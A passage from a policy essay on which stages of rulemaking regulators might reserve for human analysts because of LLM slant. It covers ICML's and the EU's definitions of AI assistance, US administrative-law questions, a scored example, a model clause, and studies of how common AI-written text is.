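The department proposed that airlines refund the baggage fee when a bag arrived more than 12 hours after a domestic flight, and it kept that limit in its rule. Claude's draft allowed 18 hours, and counted them only from when the passenger reported the bag missing until it was ready for collection at the airport. Every important change Claude made to the proposal favoured the airlines, which had sent 14 of the comments, while consumer groups sent four. Raso then repeated the exercise with only four comments,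 two from airline associations and two from travellers' groups. The new draft returned to 12 hours and came close to the department's rule.

Raso concluded that the number of comments on each side had influenced the model more than the arguments in them. That would be a serious weakness in AI policy too, since a well-funded industry can easily produce more comments. But he reports only one draft for each set of comments, and the second set was also much shorter, which may have helped the model. The department's rule is also not a correct answer, because another government might have sided with the airlines. Claude did better at summarising the comments and generally captured the main points.

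Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with a 2026 model, but newer studies cover related tasks. Spangher and colleagues asked five models, the newest of them GPT-5, to comment on the proposals in 558 rulemakings. Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched a point that a real commenter had made. The models opposed the proposal in 5.1% of their points, compared with 30.4% of people's. Arguments about values made up 4.5% of GPT-5 mini's points and 26.6% of people's. When a model and a person addressed the same issue, most models agreed most often with government bodies or industry and least often with labour unions. Unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, but less so than with the models.

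The models were standing in for the public, so the results do not show how they would perform as analysts inside an agency, and newer models may do better. Still, models that suggest improvements to almost any proposal would be little help in deciding whether a proposal should exist. An official could tell the model to argue against the rule, but she would have to think of doing so.

The results are more mixed for sorting comments. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four LLMs sort 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. In a sample that people had also labelled, the models correctly identified support or opposition 91% to 96% of the time. They disagreed far more about the comments' themes. GPT-5.4 divided the comments into 237 themes on average and Mistral's model into 137, and all four models put a comment under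 the same theme only 1.4% of the time. When the researchers gave the models a fixed list of themes written by experts, full agreement rose to 30%. Some of this disagreement is reasonable because many comments make several points, but it means an agency's choice of model affects which arguments its officials notice.

These results suggest that an authority could keep particular tasks within a stage free of AI, as well as whole stages. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), and this is the part of the work that the four models did well. An agency could allow AI for this task and still have people decide what the main arguments are. ICML, a machine-learning conference, similarly lists the tasks for which its peer reviewers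 may use AI.

### Four places to draw the line

The earliest stage that could be reserved for humans is framing, which means defining the problem and writing the first list of options. An option missing from that list gets no impact assessment or draft, and nobody comments on it unless an outsider thinks of it. Officials also grow attached to what they have already written. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida reports that some scholars think agencies become "dug in" long before comments arrive, but she says the evidence is unclear.

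A tool used at this stage can set the direction of everything that follows. Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management has commissioned an AI tool that looks for requirements that go beyond statute and compares the state's rules with its neighbours'. According to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025), the purpose is to find more rules to cut. Virginia chose that purpose openly, but a slanted LLM could narrow a government's agenda in a similar way without anyone intending it.

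Framing involves little text, so reserving it takes relatively few people. However, it may not be clear when the stage begins, because framing happens in meetings and emails, often before there is a formal document. People working without an LLM may also miss an option that it would have suggested. They can find most of the missed options by consulting one after writing their own list.

Reserving the impact assessment for people would protect the figures that ministers and journalists quote. Bias here could have large effects, for example if a model overestimated the value of AI jobs, as the models in the salary tests did. But an impact assessment requires a lot of reading and calculation, so it is among the most expensive stages to reserve. Companies and campaign groups can also challenge a published assessment by hiring economists to redo the calculations. A ministry could compromise by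 having people choose which costs and benefits to count and letting AI help with the calculations.

Final drafting is a weaker choice, although the US House of Representatives has a similar rule against using AI to finalise legislation. Officials have usually settled the main questions by then, and lawyers on every side will read the text closely. A careless or slanted definition could still create a large exemption. Speed is also a danger. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* quotes one agency's general counsel as saying of the rules it hoped to produce with AI, "We want good enough."

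Aida gives a better reason to keep people writing, and it applies more to the agency's explanation of the rule than to the rule itself. Someone who has to defend a policy in writing may find that the defence doesn't work and change her mind. A junior official told to rebut every critical comment may develop doubts while doing so, whereas an LLM given the same task will usually just write the rebuttals. Aida argues this from experience and offers no measurements.

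Reserving the final decision for people has the widest support. Reeve Bull, who directs the Virginia office, and Michael Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, disagreed at the George Washington University event about how much AI comparisons of state rules can prove, but both wanted people to make the final decisions. Reserving these decisions adds almost no cost, because ministers and agency heads already make them, and it gives the public someone to hold responsible.

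It also does little to prevent slant, as an American case shows. In 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, chose more than 1,400 humanities grants to cancel. One staff member pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. According to McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The cancellation letters carried the name of the endowment's acting chairman, who had not known that ChatGPT supplied any of the reasons. He had objected to some of the cancellations, but DOGE's staff overruled him. People made every decision, but they relied on classifications that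 none of them had properly checked.

Reserving the framing for people reduces the chance that an AI's slant shapes the rule, and reserving the decision ensures that a person answers for it. An authority worried about slant gains little from reserving only the decision. But it can reserve both, since reserving the decision takes almost no extra resources.

### What US law requires

The argument for accountability has a legal version in the United States, based on the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency must take comments, consider them, respond to the significant ones, and give reasons for its rule. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

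*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, explains why Governing for Impact thinks the Act requires substantive human involvement. It relies partly on decisions of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations. The court has said that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail in the duty to consider comments, and Ascher and Lewis reason that an LLM's summary could be skewed in the same way. The court has also allowed agencies to use complex computer models, provided that responsibility stays with "the agency rather than the computer". Agencies must explain the assumptions and methods behind such models, so by analogy an agency that relied on an LLM would have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked the LLM. An article on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s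 blog, likewise argues that the Act may already give the public a right to learn how AI contributed to a particular rule.

The argument for reserving analysis for humans is strongest against plans that leave people almost nothing to do. In 2025, for example, DOGE proposed allowing a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule, and a hundredth of a second for each comment. The argument is much weaker against letting an official use an LLM to organise the comments and then read the important ones. Agencies have broad discretion over how they consider comments, and Ascher and Lewis leave open whether such moderate uses are acceptable.

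The argument also does not support reserving the early stages, where the case based on slant is strongest, because the duty to consider comments begins only once the agency has published a proposal. Even if a rule is made entirely by people, a court can strike it down if they overlook a significant comment, and Raso thought that AI summaries could help staff overlook fewer. Banning AI from comment analysis could therefore create a legal risk as well as remove one.

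Most of this is untested. No court appears to have ruled on the use of AI in making a regulation, so at least four questions remain open:

- whether an official who reads only an LLM's summary has considered the comments;
- whether the duty to explain computer models covers LLMs;
- how much human review is enough;
- whether an LLM prompted to reject all criticism would show that the agency had a closed mind. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has proved that against an official.

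The grants case comes closest, but it did not involve a regulation. In May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She did not decide the case under the Administrative Procedure Act. An earlier order in the case may matter more for rulemaking. The government had first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. The court ordered it to supply the rest, and it produced about 3,700 more, including evidence of how staff had used ChatGPT. If other courts follow this approach, an agency may have to disclose its prompts when someone challenges a rule.

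The government also argued that ChatGPT's answers should not count against it. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the court disagreed and treated the classifications as "the Government's own". Applied to rulemaking, that principle would make agencies responsible for any AI output they adopt. It would not stop them from using AI, so it fits a duty of human approval better than a human-only restriction.

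### Recording a judgement first

An authority can partly protect a stage that it cannot afford to reserve. Under a sequence rule, analysts must record their own judgement before they see any AI output. For the impact assessment of the incident rule, it could work like this:

1. The analyst writes a short note that lists the costs and benefits she thinks matter, the options she would compare and roughly what she expects to find.
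2. She files the note in a system that records the date and prevents later changes.
3. She then uses an LLM for whatever work the authority allows.
4. She lists each point on which she changed her mind, with the reason.

The note is most useful for catching omissions. If it mentions a public register of incidents and the finished assessment doesn't, a reviewer can ask why. Without the note, she would have to think of the register herself.

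The only direct evidence comes from a small part of the study by Najera and colleagues. A human annotator labelled the main argument of 40 comments, then saw the four LLMs' labels and could revise the original ones. The annotator changed 21 of the 40. Twelve of the revised labels matched an idea that the LLMs had already produced, and nine introduced a new one. Some of the changes may have been improvements. For example, the annotator first read one comment as being about the health of poorer people, but decided that this was too narrow after seeing a passage that an LLM had quoted.

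The researchers did not measure whether the revised labels were better, and one person's behaviour cannot show how analysts in general would react. But the result suggests that seeing AI output can often change a person's reading, even after they have written it down. The experiment with faces described earlier suggests the same. A sequence rule is therefore better at revealing an LLM's influence than at preventing it. It also depends on honest effort, because a hurried analyst could write a note too vague for anything to contradict. A proud analyst might reject a good correction to defend her first view.

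### A scored example

The table below scores each stage of the incident rule from 0 to 3 on each of the six criteria. The total adds the first five columns and subtracts the last, because a large amount of reading counts against reserving a stage for humans. The scores are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| Stage | Value judgement | Fixes later stages | Hard to check | AI firms' gain | Hard to reverse | Text to read | Total |
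|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Gathering evidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Comparing options | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Impact assessment | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Drafting | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Analysing comments | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Final decision | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Later review | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

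Defining the problem scores highest because so many later choices depend on it. Confidential reports would solve the problem if it is that the regulator hears about incidents too late, but only a public register would if it is that customers never hear about them. The impact assessment gets full marks for being hard to check because the benefits depend on how many future incidents the reports would prevent, which nobody knows. Drafting gets only one point for being hard to check. Developers would benefit from a definition that left out the hospital break-in, but anyone could read it and object.

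If the regulator had enough people to reserve three stages, it would choose defining the problem, comparing options and the final decision. The impact assessment ranks fourth, so the regulator could allow AI there under a sequence rule.

If few outsiders have the expertise to challenge the regulator's work, the regulator might double the weight on how hard the output is to check. The impact assessment would then rise to 12 points and the final decision only to 11, so the assessment would take the third place. The regulator would probably still keep the decision for people, since doing so costs so little, but it would assign its extra analysts to the assessment.

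That change depends on a single point. If the regulator had given the assessment two points instead of three for being hard to check, the final decision would have stayed ahead. The first two choices are less sensitive to the scoring, because both stay in the top three when any one of the six weights is doubled. The results still depend heavily on who assigns the points, so several officials should score the stages separately before discussing them. Publishing the scores makes it harder for an authority to choose weights that suit a decision it has already made.

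Adding up points also hides how one stage affects another. In this example, the regulator may use AI to gather evidence, and the people comparing the options would then work from that evidence. If the LLM favoured studies of voluntary reporting, it could influence their list of options even though they never used an LLM themselves. They can reduce this risk by writing down a first list before they open the evidence file.

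## Defining what counts as AI assistance

Suppose the regulator in the incident example has reserved the comparison of options for people. An analyst searches the web for foreign reporting schemes, and an LLM-generated answer appears above the links. She reads half of it before noticing that an LLM wrote it. Whether she has broken the rule depends on how the regulator defined AI assistance. A loose definition would let an LLM bias the analysis through software that analysts use all day, but staff would soon ignore a definition so strict that it forbade that software altogether.

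The closest existing definitions apply to people who review research papers, assess grant applications or prepare court documents. They show what drafters have tried and how often they changed their minds, but rarely whether anyone complied.

### Four kinds of definition

A definition can list products, name a technology, list tasks or describe an effect. Most rules in force combine two or more of these.

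A list of banned products leaves little room for argument, but it soon goes out of date. In 2023, the *Funders joint statement* from the Research Funders Policy Group, a group of British funders, gave "ChatGPT or Bard" as examples of generative AI, meaning AI that creates new content such as text, images or code. Google renamed Bard Gemini within months, and the group updated the names in June 2026. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), which adopts the rules of the state's Supreme Court, still names "Google Bard". Both texts use the names only to illustrate a wider definition, so nobody could avoid the rules by switching to Gemini, as they could if the list were the whole definition.

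An authority can instead list the products it has approved and ban the rest. The US National Science Foundation forbids its reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved generative AI tools", according to the University of Rochester's *Notice to research community* (2023). New products are banned until somebody has examined them. But an approved word processor can gain an AI feature in its next update, and a data security check wouldn't reveal whether the product's answers are slanted.

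Banning a technology avoids the need to judge what the tool contributed, but the usual fault of such a ban is that it covers too much. The US National Institutes of Health notice *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from analysing grant applications with "natural language processors" as well as LLMs. Natural language processing is decades older than ChatGPT and includes some spelling checkers and spam filters. The problem has grown since the notice was issued. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *FCFCOA Practice Direction* notes that common drafting, search, transcription and document management software increasingly contains AI.

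The wording can also be too narrow. A ban on LLMs might not cover the machine-learning tool that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses to rank scientific literature. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) defines generative AI as systems that create content from a user's prompts. An email summary that appears without a prompt arguably falls outside that definition.

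Defining assistance by task avoids some of these problems, since a rule against summaries also covers next year's products. *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, from the UK's public research funder UKRI, lets assessors refine their language with generative AI but not use it for "understanding, summarising or evaluating" an application. But people can divide or rename a task. An analyst who may not ask for a summary of a foreign reporting scheme could ask ten questions about it and learn much the same. She might do this in good faith, because nobody has told her when a series of answers becomes a summary.

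A definition by effect covers any use of AI that changes the substance of the work, whatever the tool or task. The New South Wales courts forbid the use of generative AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting" a witness's written evidence. The Australian Research Council (ARC, 2026) tells grant assessors not to use AI "to assist in forming an opinion" of an application's quality. This kind of definition comes closest to the reason for reserving a stage, and nobody can get round it with a new product or a renamed task. But it is vague, and an analyst may not know whether she has complied. If biased autocomplete suggestions had shifted her views, as in the experiments described earlier, she would have to notice the change before she could report it. Compliance is also harder to check than in court, where a witness can be questioned and the answers compared with the written statement,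 because nobody can compare the analyst's assessment with the one she would have written without AI.

Regulators should also be careful about copying a definition written for another purpose. Research funders worry about confidentiality, so their joint statement forbids reviewers from entering applications into generative AI tools. An analyst could follow such a rule and still ask a chatbot for the main drawbacks of incident reporting, because the question reveals nothing confidential. To keep an AI system's slant out of the analysis, a definition has to cover the system's output, regardless of the input.

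### The text of ICML's two policies

ICML, the machine-learning conference mentioned earlier, has researchers review each other's papers. For 2026 it wrote two policies on LLMs and assigned each reviewer to one of them. Authors could insist on the stricter Policy A or accept the more permissive Policy B. The organisers had first surveyed past reviewers, but only 74 of the 500 they contacted answered. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred to review under a full ban and about 30% under a policy that allowed some LLM use.

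ICML's Policy A prohibits LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for "inadvertent use in tools that are not traditionally LLM-based". ICML gives web search and spelling and grammar checkers as examples. The exception is sensible because a reviewer might otherwise break the policy by running a web search.

Policy A's permission for search tools that are "not traditionally LLM-based" depends on what a product used to be. This made little difference when search engines only returned links, but Google now puts an LLM-written answer above many of its results. A reviewer who asks Google whether anyone has tried a method before may therefore read an LLM's answer without breaking Policy A. She would break it by typing the same question into Gemini, although Google's models write both answers.

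The word "inadvertent" narrows the exception, but ICML doesn't define it. A reviewer who searches to get the generated answer is surely not using it inadvertently, while one who wanted links and read the answer because it came first probably is. But by her tenth search, the second reviewer knows what will appear, and it is unclear whether the exception still covers her. ICML's later penalties don't settle the question, since *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers considered only whether a reviewer had used an LLM and did not judge intentions.

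The exception for search probably matters little in peer review, because the reviewer has the paper in front of her and a search answer is unlikely to evaluate it. It matters more for an analyst of AI rules, who might search for what licensing schemes cost or whether incident reporting works. The generated answer would address her question directly and could sway her, as AI summaries swayed people in the experiment with mock search results. A ministry that copied Policy A would ban chatbots, but its analysts would still see similar text at the top of their search results. The exception for grammar checkers also covers more than it once did, since many of them now offer to rewrite whole sentences.

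Policy B defines assistance by task. Reviewers may put a paper into an LLM that meets ICML's privacy conditions, ask it clarifying questions, and use it to look for related work and polish the finished review. They may not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, key points, an outline, questions for the authors or a summary.

ICML drew this line partly to fit reviewers' habits. About 70% of survey respondents said they were likely to use LLMs for polishing, and about 40% said that going without writing help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. Explaining concepts and finding related work were the next most popular uses. ICML allowed all three, even though permitting polishing ruled out some detection tools. It banned summarising, which came next, because it wanted people to do the assessing. A ministry has less need to make such concessions than a conference that relies on volunteers,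 because it pays its analysts and can give them an editor.

It makes sense to separate explanation from summary, even though the same LLM can do both. A reader who asks what a symbol in an equation means has already decided what she needs to know, but if she starts with a summary, she absorbs a view of which parts matter before she has formed her own. The ban on suggested questions is reasonable too, because a question like "Why didn't you compare your method with the older one?" is a criticism.

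The short version of Policy B doesn't mention the ban on questions or the ban on summaries. The full version adds the ban on questions, but the ban on summaries appears only in a list of examples at the end. A reviewer who had read only the short version could ask for a summary in good faith.

Some of the permissions are hard to defend. For example, reviewers may ask an LLM to find related papers and identify overlaps, but overlap is a standard reason for rejecting a paper as unoriginal, so the LLM can supply the decisive weakness without being asked for weaknesses. This permission would be even riskier in AI policy, because Betley and colleagues found that a Claude model favoured Anthropic when asked for relevant papers, among other tasks.

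In ICML's example of how to work under Policy B, the reviewer reads the paper with the LLM's help. She then writes her summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and an overall judgement with three reasons without the LLM, and returns to it only to polish the text. A sequence rule would require her to make the judgement before using the LLM. ICML's order ensures that a person writes the judgement, but the LLM may already have influenced it by then.

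### The EU's definition and the funders' rules

The EU's AI Act defines AI by technology. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate ...". These outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements and treats adaptation as optional. Inference is the main difference between AI and other software. A spam filter qualifies because it has learned from emails that people labelled, while a database search for last month's customers doesn't because it only follows an instruction.

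The Commission excludes some systems that infer in a narrow way. Its examples include linear and logistic regression, which are standard methods for estimating how one quantity depends on others. It also excludes software for testing hypotheses and drawing charts, and spreadsheets without AI functions. The Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing, much as ICML exempts tools that are not traditionally based on LLMs. The Commission says in its guidelines that no exhaustive list is possible. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

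The Act's broad definition of AI does little harm, because it only determines which systems face later, narrower tests, and the vast majority of AI systems end up with no obligations. A ban on AI assistance that used the same definition would have no later tests, so an analyst could violate it whenever her email program filtered out spam. The definition also classifies systems, whereas a stage reserved for humans needs a rule about uses. An LLM is an AI system whether an analyst uses it to correct a comma or to choose the options. Officials may still be tempted to borrow the definition, since lawmakers usually reuse existing wording. According to a handbook from Aspen Digital, existing and proposed laws that define AI almost always use a variant from one of four families.

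Funders' rules are closer to what a reserved stage needs, but they are still changing. The ARC banned assessors from using generative AI in July 2023. In a later survey of researchers and others, it announced that it would update the policy to reflect new technology and wider adoption. Since 28 April 2026, it has let assessors use generative AI only for grammar, spelling, formatting and readability. The UK may go further, as UKRI plans to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with people's decisions. Any definition therefore needs a revision date, and the ARC has set its own for November 2027.

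UKRI and the ARC treat using AI to polish text as harmless, but the New South Wales courts ban using it to alter a witness's evidence, including by rephrasing it. Judges there should not use generative AI even to proofread draft judgments, according to *Ethical and Professional Responsibility Considerations*. The courts' rules were still current in May 2026, when the Law Society of NSW included them in *Court Protocols on AI* (2026).

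The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper for England and Wales, proposes no new rule on AI in written arguments as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. The Council fears that a duty to declare AI use would raise awkward questions, because AI is becoming hard to separate from ordinary legal software. For trial witness statements, however, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to generate or rephrase the content. This distinction is reasonable because a judge can test an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, whereas a witness statement should be in the witness's own words.

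A reserved stage is more like the witness statement, because the authority wants people's own judgement, and polishing can change that judgement. For example, an analyst might write that a public register "would probably prevent some repeat incidents", and an LLM might change this to "may help to reduce incidents", which is a weaker claim.

### Hard cases

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, uses machine translation automatically in every online complaint, so the office would break a broad ban on AI technology each time it accepted one. The office reserves other work for staff, including decisions, recommendations and the choice of which complaints to handle first. But it lets AI summarise documents and improve drafts, so its practice is much looser than a reserved stage would be.

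Translation can still affect substance. If a foreign law says that developers "must" report incidents and the translation says "should", the analyst may mistake a binding scheme for a voluntary one. The drafters in New South Wales seem to have reconsidered translation. Their November 2024 text, preserved in the District Court of New South Wales' *District Court General Practice Note 2*, exempted transcription but did not mention translation. They added translation to the exemption in January 2025, before the rules took effect. The Civil Justice Council is considering whether to allow public translation tools if the user names the tool and the other side can check the result. Checking works because the original still exists, and anyone who reads the language can find the mistake.

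The same safeguard works for meeting transcripts, provided that somebody keeps the recording. But meeting software often produces a summary and a list of action points along with the transcript. The New South Wales courts exempt transcription but name Read AI, a meeting assistant, as an example of generative AI. These positions are consistent only if the rule applies to each function of the software separately. A transcript reproduces everything people said, with some errors, whereas AI-generated minutes leave things out, which could include an official's doubts about the preferred option.

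New South Wales courts have a better rule for web searches than ICML. They exempt search engines that list websites, but not those that produce "an apparently personalised textual answer". Under this rule, an analyst could follow the links but would have to ignore the answer. Search engines use machine learning to rank pages, so the list isn't neutral either, but banning ranking would amount to banning web search. The analyst can rely less on the ranking by writing down her search terms in advance and using several databases.

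Statistical software also needs a rule for each function. An analyst who runs a regression on past incidents chooses the variables herself, and a colleague with the same data and settings will get the same result. The Commission's guidelines do not count this as AI. If she has an LLM in the same program explain which trends matter, she is getting help with interpretation.

A machine-learning forecast of future incidents falls between the two. It would probably count as AI under the EU's definition, and the forecast may well be wrong. But a model trained only on incident data is unlikely to reflect an AI company's view of regulation, so the regulator could treat it like other statistical methods.

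AI-written code is harder to classify. UKRI lists generating or refining code among the substantive uses that grant applicants could declare, but a definition limited to summaries, critique and drafting would miss it. Suppose an LLM writes a script that converts reporting hours into costs. Most of the script is arithmetic, but it might drop firms that gave no figure, or count set-up costs every year instead of once. Choices like these change the total, and a reader of the finished assessment may never see them. The analyst can, though, test the script against an example she has worked out by hand, which she can't do with a judgement. A complete ban on AI-written code would be impossible to obey, because the statistical package may contain some.

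If the definition covers only officials, a ministry could hire a consultancy to compare the options, and the consultancy's staff could use an LLM without breaking the rule. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, of whom 20% had used AI in that role. It proposes that experts explain what AI they used and name the tools. The New South Wales courts are stricter. They require experts to get permission before using AI, and normally require a record of the prompts, default values and variables.

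Disclosure would be too weak a rule for a reserved stage, because the ministry would be buying assistance that its own staff may not use. A report that the consultancy had already published for other clients may be an AI-shaped source, but it needs a rule about evidence instead of one about assistance.

### A model clause

No single kind of definition handles all these cases well, but a combination can. The suggested clause below limits its scope by technology and defines the prohibited uses by task, referring to effect only for uses it doesn't list. No authority has tested it.

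1. People must carry out a reserved stage without AI assistance. This applies to officials and to anyone they engage to do part of the work.
2. AI assistance means using the output of an LLM, or of another system that has learned from data, to find, select, summarise, interpret, compare, evaluate, draft or rephrase material for the stage. It makes no difference whether the person requested the output or the software displayed it unprompted.
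3. The following do not count as AI assistance:
   - correcting spelling and grammar without rewriting sentences;
   - accessibility software that does not summarise or rewrite;
   - translating a whole document or transcribing a whole recording, if the authority keeps the original and a person checks every passage on which the analysis relies;
   - a search engine's list of sources, without a generated answer;
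   - a statistical method that the analyst has chosen and described, and that another person can repeat;
   - AI-written code for a calculation, if the analyst first wrote down the data, formulas and assumptions, and a second person has read the code and tested it against an example worked by hand.
4. A person who sees prohibited output by accident must stop reading, must not rely on it, and must record what it was about.
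5. Any other use of AI counts as AI assistance if it could change a finding, an option or the weight that the analysis gives to either. Anyone in doubt must ask a named official first, and the authority must publish the answer.
6. The authority must review this clause every year.

| Case | Result | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Allowed | The original stays on file, and a person checks the passages that matter |
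| Meeting transcript | Allowed | The recording stays on file, and a person checks the passages that matter |
| AI-generated minutes | Prohibited | They summarise and select |
| List of search results | Allowed | The analyst reads the sources herself |
| Generated search answer | Prohibited | If she sees it by accident, she stops and records it |
| Regression or forecast | Allowed | She has chosen and described the method, and a colleague can repeat it |
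| LLM's explanation of a trend | Prohibited | It interprets the results |
| AI-written code | Allowed | She specified the calculation first, and a colleague tested the code |
| Consultant's report for the reserved stage | Allowed only without AI assistance | The clause also binds the consultant |
| Consultant's existing report | Outside the clause | It is a source |

An analyst who reads half of an AI-generated answer has not broken the rule if she stops when she notices that it is generated and makes a note. This is lenient, because what she read may still influence her, but a stricter rule would give her a reason to hide that she had read it.

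The exception for code takes the most time to use. If reading and testing a short script takes a colleague as long as writing it, the analyst should write it herself. The exception for search is the least principled. The clause prohibits a tool that ranks studies for relevance, like the Environmental Protection Agency's, but allows a search engine that does something similar with web pages. An analyst can work without the ranking tool, though more slowly, but she can hardly work without search.

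## When human analysts work from AI-shaped sources

The model clause binds the analyst and anyone she hires, but not the people who wrote her sources. She could comply fully and still compare options for the incident rule using a trade association's brief that an LLM drafted and a consultant's old report for which an LLM picked the evidence. Whether the restriction still protects anything depends more on how AI was used in her sources, and on whether they share the same mistake, than on how many of them involved AI.

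### How AI reaches an analyst who never uses it

AI-written text can enter a rule most directly through public comments, because agencies sometimes adopt a commenter's words. Spangher and colleagues matched comments on US rules with the provisions that agencies later changed or added. Agencies adopted the comment's wording in about 11% of the matches with changed provisions and 26% of those with new ones. An LLM judged the matches, and similar wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. Still, a sentence written by a company's LLM could become law even if no official used AI.

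Lobbyists' briefs are mostly private, and nobody appears to have measured AI use in them. Press releases are the nearest public equivalent. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by September 2024 LLMs had written or substantially changed about 24% of the text in company press releases on one distribution service and about 14% in United Nations press releases. Consultants use LLMs too. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that Deloitte had to give the Australian government a partial refund in 2025 for a $440,000 report because AI tools had put invented references in it.

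AI can shape data as well as prose. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied the evidence that commenters cited in 40 US proceedings on AI. The researchers used Google's Gemini to extract citations from 2,664 comments and Anthropic's Claude to classify some of the harder ones. An analyst who uses their results therefore relies on an LLM to identify research articles. That seems reasonable here, because the researchers checked 623 of Claude's classifications by hand and found only three errors.

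Material can also pass through several of these routes in turn. For example, a researcher drafts a paper with an LLM, a company cites the paper in its comment, a newspaper reports the comment, and a foreign ministry cites the newspaper. The analyst then has four documents that agree, but the last three all depend on the paper.

### Polished wording and chosen facts

Suppose two companies comment on the incident rule. A small developer in Lisbon writes its own comment and has an LLM correct the English. A competitor asks an LLM for the best arguments against reporting incidents and submits the answer. Both comments are AI-shaped, but only the competitor's has an obvious way in for an LLM's slant, because an LLM chose its facts and conclusion.

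A test that judges wording can get this backwards. If the competitor's lobbyist rewrote the LLM's arguments in his own words, the test would probably pass his comment and flag the developer's. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well AI models recognise AI writing, includes both human ideas in AI prose and AI ideas in human prose.

The distinction is imperfect because polishing can change what a text claims. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three commercial models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, and models from different companies moved the essays in the same direction. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked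 to fix the grammar, turned this doubt into a plan for introducing the technology by dropping "perhaps" and adding "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

The models also saw an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have led them to make larger changes, and the researchers' measure of meaning probably counts some changes of style as changes of meaning. But Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, also observed that LLM edits often alter meaning while human edits tend to preserve it. They trained a model to edit more as people do, so developers can reduce the problem. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that an older model, Llama 3.1, added invented references when asked to improve arguments that already contained some.

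Polished wording is therefore only weak evidence of slant. Nearly all studies of the prevalence of AI text measure wording, so their figures are little help in estimating how often AI chose the content.

### What the prevalence studies counted

In August 2026, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, estimated that LLMs had helped to write 89% of the open-access biomedical papers published in December 2025. They tracked 379 words, such as "delves", that became more common after ChatGPT appeared. From the years 2018 to 2022 they projected how many papers would have contained these words without LLMs. If *p* is the projected share of texts containing a word and *q* the actual share, the share of LLM-assisted texts is at least

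(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with a projected 33%. LLM help can raise an abstract's chance of containing the word from 33% to at most 100%, so producing the excess takes LLM help in at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of abstracts. Combining many such words raised the minimum to 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. The researchers treat these minimums as estimates, which would be too high if scientists have picked up the LLMs' vocabulary. The figures also count any LLM help in any part of a paper, including light editing.

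Much of that help is probably with English. The estimate for all of 2025 was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest. But LLM assistance was about twice as common in discussion passages, where authors interpret their results, as in methods passages of the same length. An analyst can protect herself a little, with almost no extra effort, by reading a paper's methods and results before its discussion.

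*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) used an AI-text detector instead and found AI-generated text in 11.2% of medical publications as of March 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues' average for 2025 was 77%. The two studies cover different papers and months, but the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from their different methods.

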